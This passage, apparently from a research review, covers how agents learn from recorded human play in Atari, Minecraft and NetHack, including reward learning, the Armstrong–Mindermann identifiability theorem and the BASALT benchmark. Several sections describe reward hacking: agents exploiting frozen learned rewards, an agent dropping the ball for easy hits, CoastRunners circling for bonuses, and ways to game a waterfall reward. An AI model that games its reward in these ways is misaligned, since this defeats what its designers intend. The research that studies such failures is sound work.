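*Q\*bert* had the largest gain, from 800 to 32,346, because the agent found a repeatable way to lure an enemy called Coily off the edge of the pyramid. None of the demonstrators had done this. The network's predictions for better play were poor, so the gain does not show that it had modelled the game accurately.

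Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX on human novices from the Atari Grand Challenge, ranked by their game scores.

| Game | Best human play-through used | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| *Q\*bert* | 875 | 6,869 |
| *Space Invaders* | 470 | 1,092 |
| *Video Pinball* | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 1,360 | 551 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,600 | 0 |

T-REX won three of the five comparisons. The win in *Video Pinball* means little, because random play scored 30,368 in Kurin and colleagues' tests and 22,622 in Kanervisto and colleagues'. In *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*, T-REX scored far above both the novices and random play. Both failures were in games where the player must navigate a maze while balancing several objectives.

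Ranking demonstrations by game score uses the information that reward learning is supposed to replace. Brown and colleagues therefore asked paid online workers to compare videos of the trained agents' play. The majority's choice agreed with the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using the workers' rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. On simulated walking robots, it was often enough to assume that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones. An archive that follows the same players as they improve might therefore provide rankings without anyone judging the play.

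### Demonstrations plus human preferences

T-REX fixes its reward before the new agent starts playing. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept updating the reward while the agent trained. The agent first imitated three to nine play-throughs per game by an expert games tester, from the same recordings that DQfD had used. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips from the agent's play, and a reward model learned from these choices through the same formula as T-REX. The agent trained on the model's reward, and the annotator received new clips. A full run used 6,800 comparisons.

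In most runs, the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. With about 1,000 comparisons, the method already beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. In *Pong* and *Enduro*, it outscored the human demonstrator. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the agent made no progress without them, because an agent exploring at random in these games rarely does anything an annotator could prefer.

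To examine the learned reward, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model after a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agent found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly, so the predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed. One weakness was that the model was often less accurate over short intervals than over long ones, and an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment.

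When the annotator keeps judging new clips, such tricks receive poor ratings as soon as they become common. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. A reward learned once from archived recordings carries the same risk, because it is also frozen.

Some runs used human contractors as annotators instead of the program. These runs did better only in *Beamrider* and clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' choices were errors, which substantially hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The rest of the shortfall arose because the contractors rewarded something other than the score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the annotator penalised deaths, which cost no points, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotator valued hitting the ball above scoring, so the agent sometimes let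 the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

Ibarz and colleagues could see the mismatch because Atari games have a score. Nobody could tell from the annotator's choices alone whether the annotator wanted a cautious player or was trying to teach a high-scoring one and doing it badly.

### Why behaviour does not separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

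Suppose that a game offers a red door and a blue door, and a player always takes the red one. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for red | Reward for blue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the door with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Red |
| Takes the door with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Red |
| Takes red whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Red |

Three players who always choose the red door can have different goals. The first wants red, the second wants blue but picks the wrong door every time, and the third has no preference and acts out of habit. Predictions of their choices are the same in all three cases, but a helpful assistant should open the red door for the first player, the blue door for the second, and either door for the third.

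More observations of the same player do not show which explanation is right. If the player chooses between doors in a hundred other rooms, each chosen door can have a reward of 1 under the first explanation and −1 under the second, and the choices can be habits under the third. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

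When a player may be irrational, even complete knowledge of their behaviour in every environment does not determine their goal. This differs from the better-known ambiguities of reward learning. Some of those, such as whether all rewards are multiplied by two, make no difference to what a person prefers. Others disappear if an observer can watch an optimal player in enough different environments.

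A preference for simple explanations would not rule out the second and third explanations, although they may seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the player's policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each explanation in the table adds only a short instruction to such a program ("take the highest", "take the lowest" or "ignore the reward"), so all three are close to the minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the true explanation of a person's behaviour always gives another explanation of the same behaviour that is almost exactly as simple.

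They further argue that a realistic account of a person is longer than these degenerate ones, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. They support this last conjecture with examples, but they prove the claims about the degenerate and reversed explanations, provided that the programming language can express the basic operations briefly.

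People routinely infer each other's goals and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. The Atari experiments also rely on such assumptions. The Grand Challenge website displayed progress bars for the score, and researchers who rank its play-throughs by score assume that players were trying to raise it.

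### Assumptions about human error

The most common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is 1 and a player chooses a red door over a blue one 73% of the time, red is worth about one unit more than blue. Assuming that β is positive rules out a player who always wants the opposite of what they tend to choose and a player who ignores rewards. T-REX and the reward model in Ibarz et al. apply the same formula to comparisons between clips.

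Unlike noise of this kind, systematic mistakes do not average out. A player who has never noticed that the blue door opens will take the red one every time, and a noisily rational model will infer a strong preference for red. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier experiments in which repeated mistakes led such models to make this kind of error.

A more accurate model of a player's mistakes can prevent wrong conclusions and also let an observer learn from the mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Chan and colleagues that modelling the structure of human irrationality can improve reward inference compared with assuming perfect rationality. With the two doors, for example, a perfect player takes red every time, whether it is worth slightly more than blue or far more. A noisy player with β = 1 takes red 73% of the time if the difference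 is one unit and 95% of the time if it is three, so an observer can use the frequency of mistakes to estimate how much more the player values red. This depends on having the right model, because assuming the wrong β would give the wrong difference.

The same 2026 paper, which deals with human ratings of language-model answers, argues for adjusting β to the specific feedback rather than using a single β for a whole situation. If a question tends to trigger a bias, a low β for that question also discounts the judgements of people who avoided the bias.

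*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates Armstrong and Mindermann's problem and proposes learning the model of human behaviour from examples in which the reward is known. Atari recordings could in principle serve as such examples, because the score is available at every step. Using them would also require assuming that the players really cared about the score and that people make similar mistakes when their goal is not known to the observer.

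### Asking for more than recordings

Another response is to collect more kinds of feedback. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from ordinary demonstrations, identifies features of the task that they leave unclear, then points those features out to the person and asks for more demonstrations. Both rounds share one reward function, but each has its own set of β values, with a high value in the second round for every feature the person was told to consider. If a player ignored the coins in the first round but collected them after being told about them, the method could attribute the earlier behaviour to inattention rather than indifference. The researchers still had to choose the β values, which they tuned on simulated human feedback.

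Rankings, corrections and answers to questions are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them. A person who says they prefer the blue door might be mistaken or joking. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's statements about their own values change with small details such as the order of the questions. Extra feedback is still useful because an assumption such as "people usually rank what they prefer higher" is more plausible than the assumption that people play well.

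An observer may not know what a player believes, either. A player may avoid the blue door because they dislike it or because they falsely believe it is locked. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects reward learning with economists' methods for inferring both preferences and beliefs from choices. It cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward can transfer to a new environment without being fully identified, if environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states. This eases the ordinary ambiguity about rewards, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer must still assume something about how the player makes decisions.

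Several internal models of the world may fit an agent's behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible in a new situation, given all of these models. For some changes to the environment, the result is a guarantee about what the agent will do, even though its exact model remains unknown. Such results suit safety questions in which the range of possible behaviour matters more than the true motive.

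Progress on inferring human goals also requires suitable recordings. In *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, Armstrong (2020) asked for data on more than a thousand people making non-trivial decisions in fairly simple settings, such as games or puzzles. Charlie Steiner commented that a game's score is a dull stand-in for human values and suggested games with aesthetic choices, such as building a house in *The Sims*. Researchers could learn more about what people like from such choices, but they would have no score against which to check an inferred goal.

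## Minecraft and NetHack recordings without key presses

Players of some popular games have recorded more play than most research projects could pay for. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found about 270,000 hours of *Minecraft* video by searching the web. For *Dungeons and Data*, Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) collected 1.5 million games of *NetHack*, a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters, from a public server. These recordings show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. Some game videos include an overlay of the player's controller, from which a program can read the inputs, but researchers usually have to infer the missing actions or pay people to play new games with their inputs recorded.

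### MineRL and the long chain to a diamond

Minecraft players explore a randomly generated world of blocks, gather materials and craft them into tools that give access to more materials. A player who wants a diamond starts with bare hands, chops wood and turns it into planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe breaks stone, which the player uses to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe breaks iron ore, and the furnace smelts the ore for the iron pickaxe that can mine diamonds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 actions at the game's 20 steps per second.

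An agent that starts with random actions will almost never earn a reward when the task is to obtain a diamond in Minecraft. Baker and colleagues point out that collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player who already faces a tree. If the agent randomly attacks on half of its steps, the chance that any given 60 steps are all attacks is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. A diamond also requires about 12 items in sequence, so an agent with a 50% chance of obtaining each next item would reach the diamond in only about one game in 4,096. Demonstrations help because they show the agent situations and actions that it would not find by chance.

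Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) ran a public Minecraft server to collect the *MineRL* dataset. Volunteers installed a plugin that recorded all the data passing between their game and the server. The researchers could replay these data to recover every frame and action, and could re-render the game with different textures or at a different resolution. The dataset has more than 60 million frames with their actions, from over 500 hours of play.

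Players could choose tasks such as chopping trees, finding a location or obtaining a diamond, and earned in-game currency in proportion to their reward. In ordinary survival mode, they earned currency only for time played, so that the researchers did not impose a goal. The later BASALT competition used Minecraft tasks that have no score.

Guss and colleagues tested simple agents on the easiest tasks. In tree chopping, people collected the maximum of 64 logs and random play collected 3.8. DQN, which learned only from its own play, collected 3.7, and a behavioural clone collected 43.9, with a standard deviation of 31 between games. In a navigation task with a single reward at the goal, DQN never succeeded. A version that first trained on the recordings scored 6 out of 100, while human players scored 100.

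### Video PreTraining step by step

Recording enough labelled play to match the amount of video on the web would have cost OpenAI millions of dollars. Baker and colleagues therefore used a small labelled dataset to add labels to a large unlabelled one:

1. Contractors played Minecraft while software logged their keys and mouse movements.
2. An inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings. On recordings it had not seen, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements.
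3. A filter removed web video with logos, a picture of the player's face or the wrong game mode. It had learned to recognise these from 8,800 labelled images. About 70,000 of the 270,000 hours remained.
4. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining video, and a network with half a billion parameters trained on it by behavioural cloning. This took nine days on 720 graphics processors.
5. The clone trained further on a narrower set of recordings, such as videos of the first minutes of a new game.
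6. The agent then played Minecraft itself and learned from reward.

After step 4, the clone could chop trees, swim, hunt animals and sometimes craft a table. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

In step 5, further cloning on early-game web videos increased the number of crafting tables by a factor of 2.5 but added no new skills. Further cloning on recordings of contractors building a simple house in ten minutes increased the number of tables by a factor of 213, and the clone began to make wooden and stone tools. If the original rate was 0.19 per hour, this is about 40 tables per hour, far more than the contractors made or any player needs. The number of crafted items is therefore an imperfect measure of how closely the clone resembles a person.

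In step 6, the agent had ten minutes per game to obtain a diamond pickaxe and earned a reward for each item on the way. An agent without any cloning earned almost nothing. The agent that began as the general web-video clone learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but failed to smelt iron. The best agent began as the clone with extra early-game training:

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Best agent | Human players |
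|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent matched or beat the human players on the first two items, but only after playing for about 194,000 hours (22 years).

Step 6 also depended on a *KL penalty*, a term in the training loss that grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of the clone before reinforcement learning. The videos showed players using furnaces, but a furnace is useless until the agent has iron ore. While all the reward comes from wood, training can erase what the clone learned about later stages. Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after 100,000 games and never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

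### Why a past action is easier to infer than the next one

The whole method depends on the inverse dynamics model needing much less data than a clone. For a play-through of T frames, the two networks estimate different probabilities for the action at step t:

- inverse dynamics model: p(a_t | o_1, …, o_T), using all frames
- behavioural clone: π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), using only the frames up to that step

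Later frames cannot make the action more uncertain on average, and they often reveal it. In the centre square of the grid game, the current frame does not show whether the player is heading for the key or the door. An inverse dynamics model also receives the next frame, which shows the left or right side of the grid, so its loss can fall to zero.

A clone with memory could also solve this case, but it would have to learn the player's plan of fetching the key before going to the door. The inverse dynamics model only has to learn that pressing left moves the player left, whatever the player's goal. Baker and colleagues say this is probably why the model is efficient, since the mechanics of a game are much simpler than the range of things people do in it.

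Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times as data-efficient as a clone trained on the same contractor recordings. They then trained several inverse models on different amounts of data, used each to label the same videos, and trained a clone on each set of labels. The clones crafted nothing unless the inverse model had at least 10 hours of data, and improved little once it had more than 100. They put the cost of the necessary contractor data at about $2,000.

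Compounding error does not affect the labelling, because the inverse dynamics model labels video that a person has already recorded, and a wrong label does not change the other frames.

### Dreamer 4 and practice inside a learned simulation

VPT needed years of play in the real game to learn to obtain diamonds. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) asked whether an agent could learn this from recordings alone. They used 2,541 hours of OpenAI's published contractor recordings, with the original key presses, and no web video.

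Their agent, Dreamer 4, practises in a *world model*, a network that predicts the next frames of the game from earlier frames and the player's actions. The network first learns to do this from the recordings, then learns to clone the players' actions and to predict the reward for each of 20 sub-tasks, such as mining iron ore. Finally, the policy plays inside the world model and learns from the predicted rewards, with a KL penalty that keeps it near the cloned policy.

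People can also play inside the world model with a mouse and keyboard, which directly tests its accuracy. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks, including building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft simulation. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change by themselves.

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games of the real Minecraft, each lasting an hour. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item. The policies of four of the agents also received prompts naming the next sub-task.

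| Agent | Sub-task prompts | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloned from web video with extra early-game training | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clone of the contractors | No | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clone of the contractors | Yes | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Clone based on the vision-language model Gemma 3 | Yes | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Clone based on the world model | No | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
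| Clone based on the world model | Yes | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | Yes | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven games, while the behavioural clones found none. Seven successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the rise in iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% is based on far more games and shows a clear benefit from practice inside the world model. VPT found diamonds within ten minutes in almost 20% of games, a much higher rate, because it could also learn in the real game.

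The prompts made an even larger difference, raising the world-model clone's success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.1% to 16.9%. The researchers wrote the prompts as a fixed list, from "mine ten logs" to "mine diamonds", so Dreamer 4 did not have to discover the order of the steps.

Hafner and colleagues describe Dreamer 4 as using 100 times less data than VPT, but this counts all 270,000 hours of web video that Baker and colleagues found. The VPT clone trained on only the 70,000 hours that passed the filter, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. VPT also did worse in the new test than the original results suggest. The general clone obtained a crafting table in 1.7% of games, whereas Baker and colleagues counted 0.19 tables per game. The same test could produce both figures only if successful games averaged about eleven tables each, so the two tests may have differed.

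Hafner and colleagues also trained world models on all the video but only some of the key presses. With 100 hours of key presses, the model got 85% or 100% of the benefit of having them all, depending on the measure of image quality. It could also predict the effects of actions in the game's underworld when all the key presses it was trained on came from the surface. This experiment measured the accuracy of the predicted video, so it does not show that an agent could find diamonds with so few key presses.

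*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, which found diamonds in Minecraft with no human data after practising for up to 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours. It had an easier interface that let it craft an item with a single command, whereas VPT and Dreamer 4 had to drag materials around a menu with the mouse.

### Ten billion frames of NetHack

In NetHack, the player must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, take an amulet and carry it back out. The program generates a new dungeon for every game, and death is permanent. People can take years to win for the first time. The public server saved the text that the game sent to each player's terminal, which is enough to rebuild the screen, but not the player's key presses.

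Hambro and colleagues turned these files into a dataset of human play. They added a second dataset, with key presses and scores, from AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules and won a 2021 NetHack competition.

| | Human games | Bot games |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,511,228 | 109,545 |
| Players | 48,454 | 1 |
| Frames | 9.9 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Key presses recorded | No | Yes |
| Mean score | 127,218 | 10,105 |
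| Median score | 836 | 5,422 |

The mean human score is 127,218 points, 152 times the median of 836. Most games are short and end badly, while a small share of long games reach very high scores, including about 22,000 wins. The bot therefore scores far below the human mean but ranks in the top 15% of players by mean score. Researchers could use either the median or the mean to define "human level".

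Hambro and colleagues tested several ways of learning from the two datasets. They used CQL and IQL, which are reinforcement learning methods designed for fixed recordings. They also used APPO, which learns from its own play, and "kickstarting", which adds a KL penalty towards a cloned policy. For the human games, they used behavioural cloning from observations, which first fills in the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model.

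| Method | Recordings | Mean score | Share of bot mean | Share of human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Bot | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| CQL | Bot | 33 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| IQL | Bot | 160 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Behavioural cloning | Bot | 554 | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| APPO with kickstarting | Bot | 962 | 9.5% | 0.8% |
| APPO with cloning | Bot | 1,282 | 12.7% | 1.0% |
| Cloning with inferred actions | Human | 5 | 0.05% | 0.004% |
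| APPO with kickstarting, inferred actions | Human | 245 | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| APPO with cloning, inferred actions | Human | 884 | 8.7% | 0.7% |
| APPO alone | None | 868 | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Expert players are even further ahead than the last column shows, because scores in winning games are orders of magnitude above the bot's. The bot recordings raised APPO's score by almost half. The human recordings made APPO's training steadier but barely changed its score. With kickstarting, they made the result much worse.

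One likely reason is that the inverse dynamics model was trained only on random play, which reaches a tiny fraction of the situations in NetHack. It had little basis for inferring which keys experienced players press deep in the dungeon.

### Larger clones of the NetHack bot

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, suspected that earlier clones had been too small. They recorded 55 billion steps of AutoAscend's play and trained networks with 200,000 to 200 million parameters. They compared the networks on one character, the human monk, with which AutoAscend averages 17,274 points.

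Their best clone scored 7,784, or 45% of the bot's average. Behavioural cloning in the original experiments had reached 1,058 with the same character, and the best earlier method without live play 4,504. In other work, an agent that combined cloning with its own play scored 10,588.

Score and loss both improved smoothly with C, the amount of computation used in training. For the best score, the network size should grow roughly as C^0.51 and the number of recorded steps as C^0.49. Ten times the computation therefore calls for about three times as many parameters and three times as much data. The score itself follows

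score = 1 / (a × C^γ + b),

where a, b and γ are fitted constants and γ is negative. As C grows, the first term shrinks and the score approaches a ceiling of 1/b. In eight Atari games, where the demonstrators were trained agents, this ceiling equalled the demonstrator's own score. In NetHack, it was well below the bot's.

Tuyls and colleagues also found that lower loss went with higher scores in all the games. In Kanervisto and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, loss kept falling while scores barely moved, and Baker and colleagues found that loss did not reliably predict performance in Minecraft. The results may differ because Tuyls and colleagues always copied a single program, while the other two groups copied people. Tuyls and colleagues also compared the best network at each level of computation, whereas Kanervisto and colleagues followed the same network through its training.

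To investigate the low ceiling on clones' scores in NetHack, Tuyls and colleagues changed what the clone could observe. AutoAscend, the bot being cloned, keeps track of what it has encountered, and the clone's loss fell considerably as the clone's memory grew to 4,096 steps. The loss also fell when the clone received the character's inventory, which the bot uses but earlier clones usually lacked. Both results concern loss, so it is still a conjecture that more memory and the inventory would also raise the clone's score to the bot's level.

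### Why the human recordings helped more in Minecraft

Minecraft clones learned new skills when trained on more web video. Baker and colleagues trained clones on between one and 70,000 hours of it, and only those with more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. After further training on house building, only the clone with the full 70,000 hours made stone tools. That clone was also about seven times as large as the others, so the extra data may not fully explain the difference.

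The human NetHack recordings contain nearly twice as many frames as the 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, yet the clone trained on them scored five points. The number of frames therefore cannot explain the difference, but the quality of the inferred actions probably explains much of it. VPT's inverse dynamics model learned from nearly 2,000 hours of human play, while the NetHack one learned from random key presses. Experiments with smaller inverse models in Minecraft show that a clone trained on poor labels learns no crafting.

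The same explanation is plausible for NetHack, but these experiments did not test it. Hambro and colleagues suggest training the inverse model on more varied play, for instance by mixing random actions with those of a trained agent. The bot's recordings, which include key presses, could serve the same purpose for the early and middle parts of the game. Tuyls and colleagues did not use the human games because the actions are missing, but they showed that more NetHack data helps when the actions are correct, at least for copying a bot.

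Differences between the players may be another cause. Some people on the NetHack server played for fun or set themselves odd challenges, such as winning without armour, and many could look up advice that does not appear on the screen. Minecraft players also have different aims, but the first minutes of a new survival game are much alike because nearly everyone needs wood and a crafting table. Permanent death may also make copying errors more serious in NetHack, where one bad move can end a game of many thousands of steps, while a Minecraft player who dies can continue. None of these experiments isolates either effect.

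Minecraft's advantage is also less clear when each clone is compared with its own demonstrators. VPT's general clone made crafting tables at 3.5% of the contractors' rate, while the best NetHack clone reached 45% of the bot's score. These measures are too different to rank the two clones, but with cloning alone, both fell well short of their demonstrators. VPT's most impressive results came from training the clone further with reinforcement learning.

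### Language-model agents in both games

The most successful recent agents in these games are general language models that write programs to play. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents from Google DeepMind the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents divided the work through the in-game chat and controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

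In a 141-hour test in September 2026, a month before that paper appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got further in Minecraft than any earlier AI system. Tom's Hardware reports, in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, that the model retreated to farming after an exploding monster killed it.

The Gemini agents went far beyond the diamonds that VPT and Dreamer 4 were trying to reach, but they acted through Mineflayer. They did not have to turn pixels into mouse movements and key presses 20 times a second, as those two systems did. The Gemini result is evidence of long-term planning and teamwork, but it provides little evidence of how well an agent can learn from recorded play.

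*BALROG* (2024) found that all the language models it tested were very far from winning NetHack. It introduced a measure of progress that uses human games to convert an agent's dungeon level and experience into a percentage. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to 14 models in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*. When the models chose one basic command at a time, their average progress was 0.69%. With a library of ready-made routines for exploring, fighting and similar tasks, it rose to 1.98%, and the cost per game fell by 86%. The strongest model, GPT-5, reached the fourth dungeon level in 3% of games with basic commands and in 84% with the routines.

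*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, has since won the game. It did so on its third attempt, on a public server on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 turns. Kenny had spent months designing a harness, the software that stores a model's history, passes it observations and submits its actions, but for the winning run the model wrote its own without help. It could also consult the game's source code.

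One win in three attempts does not show how often the model would succeed with other characters. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, attribute the wins by bots and AI agents so far to lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters; GPT-6 Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie. Their company's software-testing tool now finds a way to win within five minutes in nearly 80% of randomly generated games. It searches through possible continuations of a game, whereas a player on a public server cannot take back a move.

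## Minecraft tasks that have no score

BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, tests agents on goals that people can describe more easily than programs can measure. For example, a short program can check whether a Minecraft player has a diamond, but not whether a waterfall is beautiful. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) announced the benchmark as a contest with four Minecraft tasks, each described in a paragraph of English, with no reward.

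Shah and colleagues wanted to address a common failure of reward functions. An agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, for example, drove in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. They argue that an agent's reward works as a complete definition of good behaviour, although it is only flawed evidence of what the designer wants. Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections provide further evidence, and better ways to learn from them could help with AI alignment.

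Researchers had mostly tested such methods on Atari games and simulated robots, where an agent can infer much of the goal from the environment alone. In many Atari games, a player who does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, so agents driven only by curiosity can score highly without receiving any reward. Minecraft players pursue many different goals, and nothing in the game favours building a waterfall over digging a hole.

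### The four tasks

The table lists the 2022 tasks and their time limits, taken from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Task | What the player must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the game inside it | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then end the game with a scenic view of it | 5 minutes |
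| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, with a gate, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village without harming the village, then show it from all sides | 12 minutes |

### How an agent could game a waterfall reward

An agent can earn the obvious rewards for the waterfall task without making a waterfall. If an entrant gives one point for ending the game with falling water in view, the agent can walk to a natural waterfall. Adding a second point for emptying the water bucket does not prevent this, because the agent can pour the water onto flat ground first.

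The entrant could require the waterfall in view to be the one the agent made. The program would then have to track that water using only screen images. Even if it could, an agent might earn full marks by pouring water over a one-block ledge and pressing the camera against it, which few people would call beautiful or scenic.

The organisers' behavioural clone made a similar mistake, though it had no reward to exploit. It walked towards waterfalls but rarely created one. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because only a tiny fraction of the recorded actions are pouring water. The organisers add on AIcrowd's competition page, *Problem Statements*, that an agent without memory can hardly tell its own waterfall from a natural one.

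### What entrants received and what the rules allowed

In 2021, entrants received 40 to 80 recorded human attempts at each task and the code for the behavioural cloning agent. In 2022, they received thousands of recordings and OpenAI's VPT models. Training for all four tasks could take at most four days of computation and ten hours of human feedback.

Entrants could write their own rewards and scripts. They were mainly prohibited from taking information from inside the Minecraft simulator, such as the distance to the nearest tree, because the real world offers no such data. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *BASALT A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback* objected that this freedom made the contest less interesting. Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, replied that if rewards are hard to specify, there should be tasks where people fail even when they are free to try writing them. Shah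 was less certain about hand-written rules of behaviour, but predicted that they would not suffice either unless an entrant put a great deal of work into them.

### How comparisons become ratings

A judge watches videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same Minecraft world, then picks the better one or declares a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill turns many such choices into a skill estimate for each agent. The estimate has a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. If A beats B, and draws are ignored for simplicity, the standard update is

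- A's mean rises by (σ_A² / c) × v
- B's mean falls by (σ_B² / c) × v

where c² = 2β² + σ_A² + σ_B², and β is the usual variation in an agent's performance from one match to the next. The factor v measures how surprising the result is. It equals φ(t) / Φ(t), where t = (μ_A − μ_B) / c, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of t.

Suppose A is new and has TrueSkill's usual starting values, a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33. B has the same mean, but many comparisons have reduced its uncertainty to 0.7, a typical final value in the 2021 contest. With the usual β of 4.17, c is 10.23. The means are equal, so t is 0 and v is 0.80. If A wins, its mean rises by 5.4 to 30.4, while B's falls by only 0.04, because one result adds little information about an agent that judges have already seen many times. A's uncertainty falls from 8.33 to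 6.33. If B's mean had been 35, the win would have been more surprising and A would have gained 10.2 points.

To combine ratings across tasks, the organisers subtract each task's average rating and divide by the standard deviation across agents, or by 1 if the standard deviation is below 1. Without that minimum, tiny differences on a task that no agent can do would have a large effect on the final ranking. Scores depend on who else took part, so scores from 2021 and 2022 are not comparable.

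### The 2021 competition

Three teams finished close together and well ahead of the others in the 2021 competition, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). KAIROS scored 0.67, obsidian 0.61 and NotYourRL 0.55, while the organisers' behavioural-cloning agent scored −0.21. Another round of judging could have changed the order of the top three.

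The KAIROS team labelled about 82,000 images to train a classifier that recognised caves, mountains, animals and other features. A hand-written program used the classifier's output to choose the next sub-task. The agent learned to navigate through behavioural cloning, while scripts controlled most of its other actions. KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, but close to the average on the other three.

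Obsidian used almost no hand-written knowledge. Its method, IQ-Learn, learns action values from demonstrations, and these values imply both a reward and a policy. The network had a memory, which helped the agent stay near its waterfall and end the game instead of wandering off.

NotYourRL combined DQfD, the Atari method that learns from demonstrations and reward, with a reward model trained on preferences. The team had no time to collect human judgements, so it used a program to generate the preferences. The program ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent. A model can distinguish people from a clumsy agent by how smoothly they move, without learning anything about waterfalls. The team submitted the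 version that had learned only by imitation.

None of the top teams used live human feedback, although the contest was meant to promote it. Even on FindCave, the easiest task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people. On the house task, all entries had similar scores.

### The 2022 competition

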